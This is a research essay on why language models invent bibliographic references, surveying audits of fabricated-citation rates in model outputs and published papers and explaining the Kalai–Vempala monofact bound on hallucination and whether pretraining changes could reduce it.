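# Hallucinated citations and references: could changes to pretraining reduce them without post-training?

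## What is a hallucinated reference, and at which stage of training could it be prevented?

A hallucinated reference is one that a language model generates and that matches no existing work. It looks like any other entry in a bibliography, with authors, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers. Lawyers have filed hallucinated references in court, and researchers have published them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 of them entered scientific papers in 2025. The organisers of ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, threw out more than 100 accepted papers after experts confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent works.

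Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing. RFM analysis sorts customers by how recently and how often they buy, and how much they spend. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to suggest recent academic papers on the subject in a fixed bibliographic style. The model produced a 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" (CLV stands for customer lifetime value). It attributed the article to Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora and placed it on pages 1–10 of volume 12, issue 1, of the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*.

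There is no such article, but several of its parts are real. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a 2007 paper, with a third author, on the emotions that products evoke in buyers. GPT-4.1's citation has their surnames but gets both initials wrong. The title opens like that of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis". The journal also exists and had reached volume 14 by 2013, so volume 12 is plausible for 2010. Niimi found no source for the rest of the title or the page numbers, and concluded that the model had combined several genuine entries. That conclusion rests on resemblance, since outsiders cannot search GPT-4.1's training text. The Decoder's article *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reported that GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, often finds citations with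 titles and authors mixed or paraphrased from real publications.

### Kinds of reference error

A reader who looks for the RFM article will find nothing. Other generated references are only partly wrong, meaning that they lead to a real work but describe it incorrectly. When Niimi asked for papers on transformers, the design behind most current language models, GPT-4.1 returned "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention". The paper exists under that title and the first author is right, but the model made up the co-authors, venue, volume and pages. According to the survey of earlier work in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models get titles right most often and DOIs, the permanent identifiers of articles, least often, and every model has trouble with volume and page numbers.

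It is not always clear whether a reference is hallucinated or only partly wrong. GPT-4.1 also gave Niimi a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". No paper has that title, but the listed authors and journal belong to a well-known 2020 article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. Niimi scored the record as a garbled version of that article, though a stricter judge could fairly have called it an invention. Kalai and Vempala (2024) face the same difficulty in their mathematical treatment, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They suggest leaving out minor variants, such as a reference with a different middle name, because these fall in a "grey area" between fact and hallucination.

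Researchers define a hallucinated reference differently, which affects the rates they report. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare five fields with the catalogue record: title, authors, identifier, venue and year. One clear mismatch makes the whole reference "fake", though they allow some slack, for instance where a preprint later appeared in a journal. The Mega reference would be fake under this rule, while Niimi counts it as partly wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, calls a reference hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the entry contains demonstrably fabricated details. An entry that merely omits an author does not qualify. The definition matters a good deal because, of the 100 records Niimi checked, 68 were partly wrong and only 17 were for non-existent works.

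A reference can also be accurate in every bibliographic detail but cite a work that does not support the claim attached to it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web before answering, and judged that 30.6% distorted their sources, all of which were real pages. Legal filings often contain several kinds of error at once. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on AI-generated falsehoods, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresentation for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous.

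Models misrepresent real sources mostly because of errors in reading and selection. This can happen even when the document is in the model's context, and a perfect memory for bibliographies would not prevent it. The question about pretraining therefore concerns only references to works that do not exist and references that give wrong bibliographic details for real works.

### How a model is made

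A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, or, in the logarithms that Kalai and Vempala use:

log D(t₁ … tₘ) = log D(t₁) + log D(t₂ | t₁) + … + log D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Here D is the model, t₁ to tₘ are the tokens, and the bar means "given". A program generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

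The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out roughly random. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses an enormous body of text called the training corpus. It repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually comes next in the text becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

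In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers (instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning), or they have it produce answers and reinforce those that people or automatic checks prefer. They can also train abstention, so that the model more often declines to answer or admits that it does not know. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives the full training recipe for a family of models. The largest, with about 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge. The team trained abstention later, as part of one of five courses of reinforcement learning.

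Finally, a product may give the finished model a search engine. The product then adds the retrieved documents to the text the model is continuing, without changing the model's parameters. A model that answers without such help is working closed-book. Search helps with references, but a model connected to a bibliographic database can still invent or corrupt details while it processes the results, as *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out.

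### Why a model can write a reference that it has never seen

Nothing in this procedure looks a reference up. Consider the moment at which GPT-4.1 had written "RFM and CLV: Using". If training had fixed the 2005 paper firmly in the parameters, nearly all the probability would have gone to "iso-value curves". If it had left only a faint trace, the probability would have spread over the words that usually follow "Using" in marketing titles, and "Customer Data" is a very natural choice. From then on every token had to fit a title about customer data, and the real paper was out of reach. (Niimi did not measure these probabilities, so this is a reconstruction.)

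Each step in such a sequence can be sensible even when the whole reference is false. Suppose a field has 100 articles in 20 journals, and a model has learned every team of authors, title and journal, but not which belong together. It can produce 100 × 100 × 20 = 200,000 references, of which 100 are real. Kalai and Vempala note more generally that there are "vastly more plausible citations than existing ones".

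The form of a reference is far easier to learn than its content. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) observes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave a bracket open, because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns. A model can't work out a pet's birthday from such patterns, so it can only guess if it hasn't stored the date. In references, the field order and italics are regular across millions of examples, but the model has to memorise that a certain article starts on page 415. Training text also doesn't label statements as true or false, so the model gets no signal from it that a well-formed reference might be wrong. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, the chatbot gave three different wrong titles.

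Kalai and Vempala show that writing one token at a time does not force a language model to invent references. The equation above holds for any distribution over texts, including one that gives invented references zero probability. A model could therefore, in principle, write token by token and never produce a false reference, though they allow that computational limits might prevent a transformer from doing so. Token-by-token writing makes invention possible, but some further cause has to explain why it happens so often.

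### Where pretraining ends

Niimi tested GPT-4.1 after both pretraining and post-training, so its errors do not show which stage caused them. The wording of the request also contributed. For the 100 records, Niimi told the model to leave a field empty if unsure, but also to return structured data with no explanation, which Niimi says effectively ruled out answering "I don't know".

What pretraining could achieve depends on what counts as pretraining, which is hard to define because most developers now add a stage called mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. In *K2-Horizon*, mid-training uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another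 open model, groups pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer documents as base-model training, separate from post-training.

That grouping is the sensible one here. Anything that shapes the base model counts as a change to pretraining:

- the selection and cleaning of the training corpus, how often a document or a fact recurs in it, and any labels attached to the text, such as a note of its source
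- the training objective, meaning what the computer rewards when it adjusts the parameters
- the architecture, including a store of documents that the model learns to consult during pretraining

Continued pretraining, the further training of a pretrained model on text from one domain, also counts. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) distinguishes it from mid-training because continued pretraining need not preserve the original mix of data, but both add knowledge by having the model predict ordinary text. Instruction tuning, training on preferences or rewards, and attaching a search engine to a finished model do not count.

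| Stage | What the model learns from | Scale for the largest *K2-Horizon* model | A change to pretraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting the next token of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text | 15.1 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Mid-training | The same task on more selective text | About 1.9 trillion tokens | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for its own attempts at tasks | 4.7 days | No |
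| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations of good behaviour | 330 billion tokens | No |
| Search at the time of use | Nothing, as the parameters stay fixed | – | No |

The line between pretraining and post-training is partly a convention. Supervised fine-tuning usually works by next-token prediction too, so it differs from pretraining in its material, which consists of demonstrations of how to respond. Developers have been moving that material to earlier stages. The K2 Team put text in the style of instruction tuning into the pretraining corpus, and records of AI agents at work into mid-training. If a corpus contained many examples of people declining to name a source they could not remember, a base model might pick up some of the caution that developers normally add later. By the definition above, that would be a change to pretraining, though in effect it would also be post-training. Any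 improvement would be weak evidence that the model had learned its references better.

Kalai and Vempala suggested that changes to pretraining alone might correct hallucinated references, but did not test the idea. Authors and publishers spread real references widely, through bibliographies, indexes and CVs, so why do models invent false ones?

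## How often do models invent references?

Two audits from early 2026 tested whether references supplied by language models existed. The share that didn't exist ranged from 11% for one model to 95% for another. The share is lower in published papers, mostly below 1%, because people still choose most references themselves and remove some of the invented ones.

### Asking models for references

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. For each of 40 computer science fields, they named a sample paper, asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, and forbade an empty list. A program then searched for each title in DBLP (a computer science bibliography), Google Scholar and the wider web. It rejected a reference if it found no title at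 least 90% similar, a threshold that allows a difference of one or two words in a long title.

The program did not check authors, year or venue, so the "Mega" reference with its made-up co-authors would pass, while the invented RFM article would fail. Half of the 331,809 references that the program could read failed. DeepSeek's V3.1 had the lowest failure rate, 14.23%, Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, 94.93%, and GPT-5's was 50.92%. The team checked 400 of the failures by hand and judged that the program was right to fail 392.

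*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten smaller or mid-range commercial models without search, including GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. The prompts covered about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some asked for seminal papers and others for recent advances. Both kinds told the model to list at least eight papers but to cite only those it was confident existed. A third kind gave the model a list of candidate papers and asked it to pick five.

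Naser compared the resulting 69,557 references with three databases (Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and gave each a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Anything below 80 counted as hallucinated. By that rule the rates ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

In the same audit, no model produced a formal citation in 3,030 answers to control prompts that explicitly told the models not to cite specific papers. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the hallucination, but this result shows only that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show how often they would cite papers, or invent them, if the prompt neither requested nor forbade citations.

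### Why the rates differ so widely

Two models appear in both audits, and their results show how much depends on the test.

| Model | No similar title found (computer science) | Score below 80 (four fields) | Score below 65 (four fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

The first column comes from Xu and colleagues, and the others come from Naser, who also tried a more lenient cut-off of 65. DeepSeek's rate doubles from the first column to the second, while the rate for Meta's Llama falls by a quarter.

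The scoring is part of the explanation. "RFM and CLV: Using iso-value curves for customer base analysis" is a real 2005 paper, but a reference with the right authors and year and no subtitle would share only three of the title's ten words. It would score under 60, and Naser's method would classify it as hallucinated at either cut-off. A reference with the full title, the right year and entirely wrong authors would score 80 and pass.

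Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 65 reduces the rate across all ten models from 42% to 17%, which is probably closer to the rate of hallucinated references as defined here. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. It also found that 8 of 75 references scoring below 65 were real. Most references that scored below 80 were therefore only partly wrong, like most of Niimi's 100 records.

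Failure rates also depended on the task. When Naser asked for recent work, 74.1% of references failed under the strict rule, compared with 55.0% for seminal work. Both figures are higher than the overall 42%, presumably because the total includes references that models picked from a supplied list of real papers. The headline rates therefore understate how often these models failed when relying on memory.

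The rate of invented references also varies by subject. In *GHOSTCITE*, the average was 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries. Naser found 26.6% for language processing and AI and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes mostly in subscription journals and has a smaller presence online. Rates can differ just as sharply within one field. In a study of GPT-4o by Linardon and colleagues, which Naser summarises, 6% of references on major depressive disorder were fabricated, compared with 28–29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

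References with more recent dates are more often invalid. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The 2025 figure is weak evidence of how well models remember papers, because much of that year's literature appeared after the models' training text had been collected. The rise over earlier years is more informative, but it may also occur because models tend to give invented references recent dates.

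Rates also differ between models, and newer models are not always better. Under the strict rule, the rate for OpenAI's small model fell from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5). In the two families where Naser could compare sizes within a generation, the larger model did better. According to Naser, Walters and Wilder's 2023 study found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. That study used different prompts and checks from the 2026 audits, so their results don't form a trend.

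xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave no valid references in artificial intelligence, mostly because it pieced its answers together from the sample paper in the prompt. The number of references requested made little difference on average, with 53% invalid for requests of 10 and 54% for requests of 30.

Despite these differences, references that models produce repeatedly are more likely to be real. Among the models Naser tested, 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Some of that agreement may concern papers from the supplied lists, which every model saw. Across three runs of the same prompt on a single model, 28.6% of the references that appeared once were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Xu and colleagues also found that valid references were more stable from run to run, and that the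 most frequent ones were famous papers such as "U-Net" in computer vision.

We would expect this if models had stored the well-known works and were making up the rest. A famous paper appears in much the same form in every developer's training text. An invented title results from a series of random choices among plausible words, and two models, or two runs of the same model, seldom make the same choices.

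### With and without search

Naser's rates are all for models working without search. Xu and colleagues ran their prompts with and without search, and the average share of invalid references was slightly higher with it (54.78%) than without it (52.65%). GPT-5's share rose much more, from 42.5% without search to 59.0% with it.

Search may still help. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers, and they warn that its search setting may not have switched on the developers' own search tools. They also turned on step-by-step reasoning along with search, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A fair test would confirm that the model had run a search and then compare its references with what the search returned.

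Neither audit includes a model from the second half of 2026. Naser also left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, as well as models specialised in reasoning. The percentages therefore describe older and often cheaper models, and the best current ones may do considerably better from memory.

### Separating invention from ordinary error

Published papers pose a different problem, because even before ChatGPT, people were citing works that nobody can find. Xu and colleagues also examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, and found an invalid reference in 0.85% of those from 2020. A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, but those proceedings contain no such paper. Sixteen papers give the same wrong title for a real work called "AugMix". The team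 traced that mistake to the citation button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

Yin and five co-authors address this by measuring change over time. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources, and searched Google Scholar for the titles still unmatched. Some references always stayed unmatched because of garbled text or obscure journals. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, and then it climbed.

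The estimate rests on the size of that climb. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, the same team, give the regression:

U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + η

U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one. The term γᵥ accounts for lasting differences between the journals and other venues cited, α is a constant, and η is the remaining noise. The term εₜ is the change in the probability of a failed match between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and month t. Multiplying εₜ by the number of references in month t gives the estimated number of hallucinated ones.

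If 3 references in 1,000 went unmatched before ChatGPT and 7 in 1,000 do now, the team attributes the extra 4 to language models. This doesn't identify which references are hallucinated, but it implies that an unmatched reference now has a 4/7 chance of being hallucinated. To test such predictions, the team had students search for 100 unmatched references from each of the four sources, all from the third quarter of 2025. For every source, the predicted share of hallucinated references was within the margin of error of the students' count.

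By August 2025, the last month of data, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. The team estimated the 2025 total of 146,932 by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extending it to December, so part of the figure is a forecast. The estimate is otherwise conservative, because the matching rules allow small differences in titles and the count excludes references with a real title but invented authors.

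The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their 2022 level. If commercial "paper mills", which sell fraudulent manuscripts, began inventing more references without using language models, the estimate would include those too. Still, Yin's team found more excess references in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). Authors listed in the invented references are 22.2% less likely than usual to match a real researcher, but those who do match have published 68.8% more papers than authors listed in comparable real references. This pattern would be expected if models tend to produce the names that appeared most often in their training data.

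### Biomedical papers

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz and colleagues on fabricated references in biomedicine. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In one 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were made up, each tailored to the topic and attributed to real urologists.

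CIDRAP gives rates of 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. These seem to be counts of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, with some papers having several. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) puts affected papers at one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026, or 36 per 10,000, so the 56.9 is probably not a count of affected papers. Because the rates are per paper, 56.9 also does not mean that 0.57% of references are fake.

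Over the whole period, one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated. The rate at the end of 2025 works out to roughly one in 7,500, given an average of 39 checked references per paper. Yin's team estimated about one in 370 for the same archive in August 2025, which is about twenty times that rate.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the *Lancet* audit selected references. According to the magazine *Practical Neurology*, the audit left out references without a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no genuine identifier, so the audit would never have checked many of the fabricated references. It also estimated how many of its detections were right (91%), but not how many fabrications it missed. So the *Lancet* figures are better evidence of a steep rise than of the total.

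### Conferences and journals

Audits of conferences usually report the share of papers with at least one invented reference, which is larger than the share of references that are invented. If 0.5% of references were invented and spread randomly across papers, about 18% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined accepted papers from three machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and from USENIX Security. Usually less than 1% of references failed the check, but in 2025 about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Xu and colleagues studied eight conferences, including these two, and found an invalid reference in only 1.61% of papers from 2025. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Russinovich and colleagues count a real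 title with a substantially wrong list of authors, while Xu and colleagues look only at titles. Xu's team also reviewed every flagged reference by hand and found that more than half were valid.

*Testing Our Foundations* found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of them were at one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026, where 2.3% of papers were affected. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that the share of affected papers at the ACL conferences rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, as reported by Naddaf and Quill (2026) in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*.

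Naddaf and Quill's own investigation, for *Nature*, went beyond computer science and medicine. The company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 2025 publications from five large publishers, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist, 22 had genuine references, and 13 were unclear. A rate of 65 in 4,000 would mean that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 have an invalid reference. The true number could well be higher, because nobody checked the other 3,900 by hand.

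### What the figures leave open

The number of invented references in published work depends as much on how people use models as on what the models produce. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submitted manuscripts as in published work. But Yin's team estimates that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints survive into the journal version, and they can then return as training data. A rise in invented references in published work may mean only that more authors use models or that fewer check the results, so it does not show that models have become worse at references.

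The tests of model output bear more directly on the question about pretraining, but like Niimi's test they used post-trained models, and post-training could push the rate either way. Training a model to be helpful may teach it to fill a list of 30 references when it knows only 12, while training it to be cautious may have the opposite effect. GPT-5-mini produced fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini from the same prompts, and Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained it to cite only when confident. If so, its low rate is partly due to restraint rather than better memory. Naser considers changes in the training data and in post-training as explanations for the decline from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5, but has no way to tell them apart.

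The differences between fields and between famous and obscure papers suggest that pretraining plays a part, since most of the literature a model is trained on is in its pretraining data. But to measure how much pretraining contributes, researchers would have to test a base model and the assistant made from it on the same set of works, all published before the training text was collected. They would also need to know how often each work appeared in that text.

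## Why does the statistical theory of hallucination not predict invented references?

Kalai and Vempala proved that a well-calibrated base model must invent some kinds of fact, at a rate close to the share of its training text made up of facts that appear only once, which they call monofacts. Training text usually mentions a book or article many times, so the theorem gives little reason to expect invented references, and Kalai and Vempala suspected another cause.

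### Facts that no rule can supply

The theorem covers arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. A reader could not work out whether that is true from any amount of other text. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from a rule, and a model that has learned the rule can write correct inequalities that nobody has written before. References are arbitrary too, since someone who knew every other paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee still could not deduce that they published one about iso-value curves in 2005.

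The mathematical setting is easier for the model than real conditions. The corpus consists of n independent documents from one unchanging source. Each document contains at most one fact and no falsehoods. The model generates text without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions to show that hallucination would occur even if developers could remove every error from the training text.

They also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber facts:

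|F| ≤ e⁻ˢ × |H|

Here F is the set of facts, H is the set of plausible falsehoods, and a larger s means facts are rarer. References fit this easily. Even with a fixed list of titles, the imaginary field with 100 articles and 20 journals had 1,999 false references for every real one.

The theory's most demanding assumption is that, given the corpus, every statement missing from it is equally likely to be true. A relaxed version allows some statements to be up to r times as likely as the average, which weakens the bound accordingly. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) objects that the assumption leaves almost no room for scientific discovery, since a model could never tell unseen truths from falsehoods. The paper proposes a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If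 each has an even chance of being true, a model drawing from the frontier makes, on average, one discovery for every hallucination. In the paper's experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more monofacts made more correct new predictions.

The original assumption is closer to the truth for references. A made-up title hardly ever matches a real paper's title by chance, though a model that has seen the 2018 and 2020 editions of an annual report could safely guess that there was one in 2019.

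### Calibration over facts

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For language models, researchers had usually checked calibration token by token. Kalai and Vempala argue that this isn't very informative, because trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are calibrated by this measure but write mostly gibberish. The same fact can also be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

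They therefore add up the probabilities of all the documents that make the same statement. Let g(y) be the model's total probability for statement y, and let p(y) be the frequency of y in the source of the training text. The model is calibrated if, for every value z, the statements with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z.

Miscalibration is a number between 0 and 1. To calculate it, one groups the statements to which the model gives about the same probability and replaces each p(y) with the average for its group. Miscalibration is the largest amount by which the resulting distribution and g differ on the probability of any set of statements.

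There are good reasons to expect base models to be fairly well calibrated. Pretraining minimises a loss that falls as the model's predictions improve. If scaling all the model's higher probabilities up or down by one factor would reduce the loss, training can still easily improve the model. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also "remarkably calibrated" on the meaning of open-ended answers, in tests on four datasets. These kinds of calibration are narrower than the one in the theorem, which covers every fact a model might write unprompted and, for many models, takes too much computation to measure.

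### The bound

Suppose someone takes one more document from the source after the corpus is complete. The missing mass is the probability that this document states a fact missing from the corpus. It depends on text that nobody has collected, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate it, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the corpus, divided by the number of fact mentions. In this setting, it is the monofact rate.

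It works because a mention picked at random from the corpus states a fact that appears nowhere else exactly when that fact is a monofact. The monofact rate is therefore the probability that a mention is new relative to the other n − 1. That is almost the same as the probability that the next mention will be new relative to all n.

With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

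hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × |F| / |H| − 7/√n

The last two terms are usually small. For 100 million mentions, 7/√n is 0.0007. With a million plausible false references for each real one, the term before it is 0.0003. But in the imaginary field with 1,999 false references for each real one, that term would be 0.15, and the bound would be uninformative for any monofact rate below 15%.

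If monofacts make up 20% of the mentions in a corpus, for example, about 20% of further text from the same source will state facts that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model matches the frequencies of the source, so about 20% of its output must also be statements that the corpus lacks. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all such statements are false, so almost the whole 20% is hallucination.

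Calibration fixes only the average probability within a group of statements, so a calibrated model could in principle hallucinate less by putting seen and unseen statements in the same group and shifting probability towards the seen ones. Kalai and Vempala show that this helps very little, because the probability of the missing facts is spread over so many candidates that a small group of them has hardly any to shift.

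They also show that no one could prove a much higher minimum. Their counterexample is an algorithm that memorises every fact in the corpus. It usually repeats one at random, but with probability equal to the monofact rate it picks a random unseen statement instead. This makes it almost perfectly calibrated, and it hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. They admit that it would be useless as a language model.

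A miscalibrated model can avoid the bound. For example, a model that only repeats its training text never invents anything. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model can avoid the bound with little loss of accuracy. If any model is changed to repeat training text 99% of the time and otherwise generate as before, fewer than 1% of its outputs can be hallucinations, and its loss rises by at most log 100, or about 6.6 bits, per document. That increase is small for a long document, but pretraining optimizes for even small reductions in loss, so it does not lead to this kind of model on its own.

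### Why references look like an exception

The monofact rate is a share of mentions, not of works. The difference is large when some works are famous, as in this invented corpus with 100 million mentions of 10 million works:

| Works | Average mentions of each | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million well-known works | 40 | 80 million |
| 3 million less-known works | 5 | 15 million |
| 5 million obscure works | 1 | 5 million |

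Half of the works are monofacts, but they account for only 5 million of the 100 million mentions, so the monofact rate is 5%. Subtracting the two small terms lowers this slightly, so a perfectly calibrated model would have to invent at least 4.9% of its references. By contrast, if 50 million of 100 million reports of people's lunches each described a meal that no other report mentioned, the monofact rate would be 50%, and a calibrated model would have to invent about half of the lunches it described.

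Kalai and Vempala expect the rate for references to be low because publication is a form of advertising. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs and their institutions' websites, and competing indexes such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar are meant to list everything. They make an exception for papers so new, perhaps a day old, that nothing else refers to them yet. Their expectation is based on common sense, and they do not count mentions in any corpus.

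If works do recur, something other than missing information must cause the inventions. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause is limited capacity. A model may have many more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to encode everything else in the corpus. The information would then have been available during training, but the model did not retain it. They note that this would also justify giving a model a database to consult, even one built only from its own training text.

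They conclude from this that correcting hallucinated references "may be doable by modifying the pre-training pipeline without post-training". They do not expect this to work for facts like the lunch reports, where monofacts are common.

This is a conjecture from the paper's concluding section, and Kalai and Vempala ran no experiment to test it. They mention in the abstract that different architectures and learning algorithms may help, but they don't describe a particular modification.

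### A low bound does not mean a low rate

The theorem gives only a minimum hallucination rate. When that minimum is 5%, a perfectly calibrated model can have an actual rate of 5% or 95%. Kalai and Vempala mention the extreme case of a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability. It is calibrated because the average over all statements is correct, yet almost everything it writes is false.

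Suppose, as a less extreme case, that a model has capacity for only the 2 million well-known works in the table. It gives each of them the right probability, 80% in total, and spreads the other 20% evenly over every other plausible reference, because it can't distinguish the other 8 million real works from false ones. This model is perfectly calibrated too, but about 20% of its references are invented, four times the monofact rate. The extra 15 percentage points come from the works that appeared five times each, which the model has no capacity for.

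Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a related result that does not involve the monofact rate. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement absent from the training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, and with a probability of at least 1 − d:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K / (d × |U|))

K is the largest possible number of facts, U is the set of unseen statements, and d is the accepted chance that the inequality fails. Because U contains vastly more than K statements, nearly everything new that a model produces is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. A larger corpus does not help if the model keeps producing new statements. The model with room for 2 million works has an innovation rate of about 20%, so this result gives the right answer, while the monofact bound gives 5%.

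A developer with access to the training corpus could estimate the innovation rate for references by searching it for each reference the model writes. In their own, much simpler test, Das and Srivastava trained small n-gram models, which choose each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then asked people and AI judges whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that were new.

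*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports the first experiments on the original bound. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each naming an actor, a co-star, the film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by repeating some statements more than others. As the monofact rate rose, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It could stay below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned larger models, including versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies, and these models hallucinated less when the biographies contained fewer monofacts.

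The near-zero rate for films that recurred fits the conjecture about references but doesn't show that repetition was the cause. The training set always had the same size, so when statements recurred more often there were generally fewer different ones to learn. A model might have done well because it saw each fact repeatedly or because it had few facts to store. The conjecture is about works that recur and still number in the tens of millions, as they may in a real corpus.

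Appearing more than once in the training data does not seem to be enough for a model to reproduce a reference accurately. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 reproduced bibliographic records almost word for word only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. A paper with 50 citations is far below that threshold, even though it is presumably not a monofact.

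### Narrow topics, prompts and page numbers

A monofact rate of 5% is also an average over all works, but people usually ask about one subject. Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several types of fact, each with its own monofact rate and miscalibration. Their examples of types include references and social media posts, but references on a single subject could also be a type.

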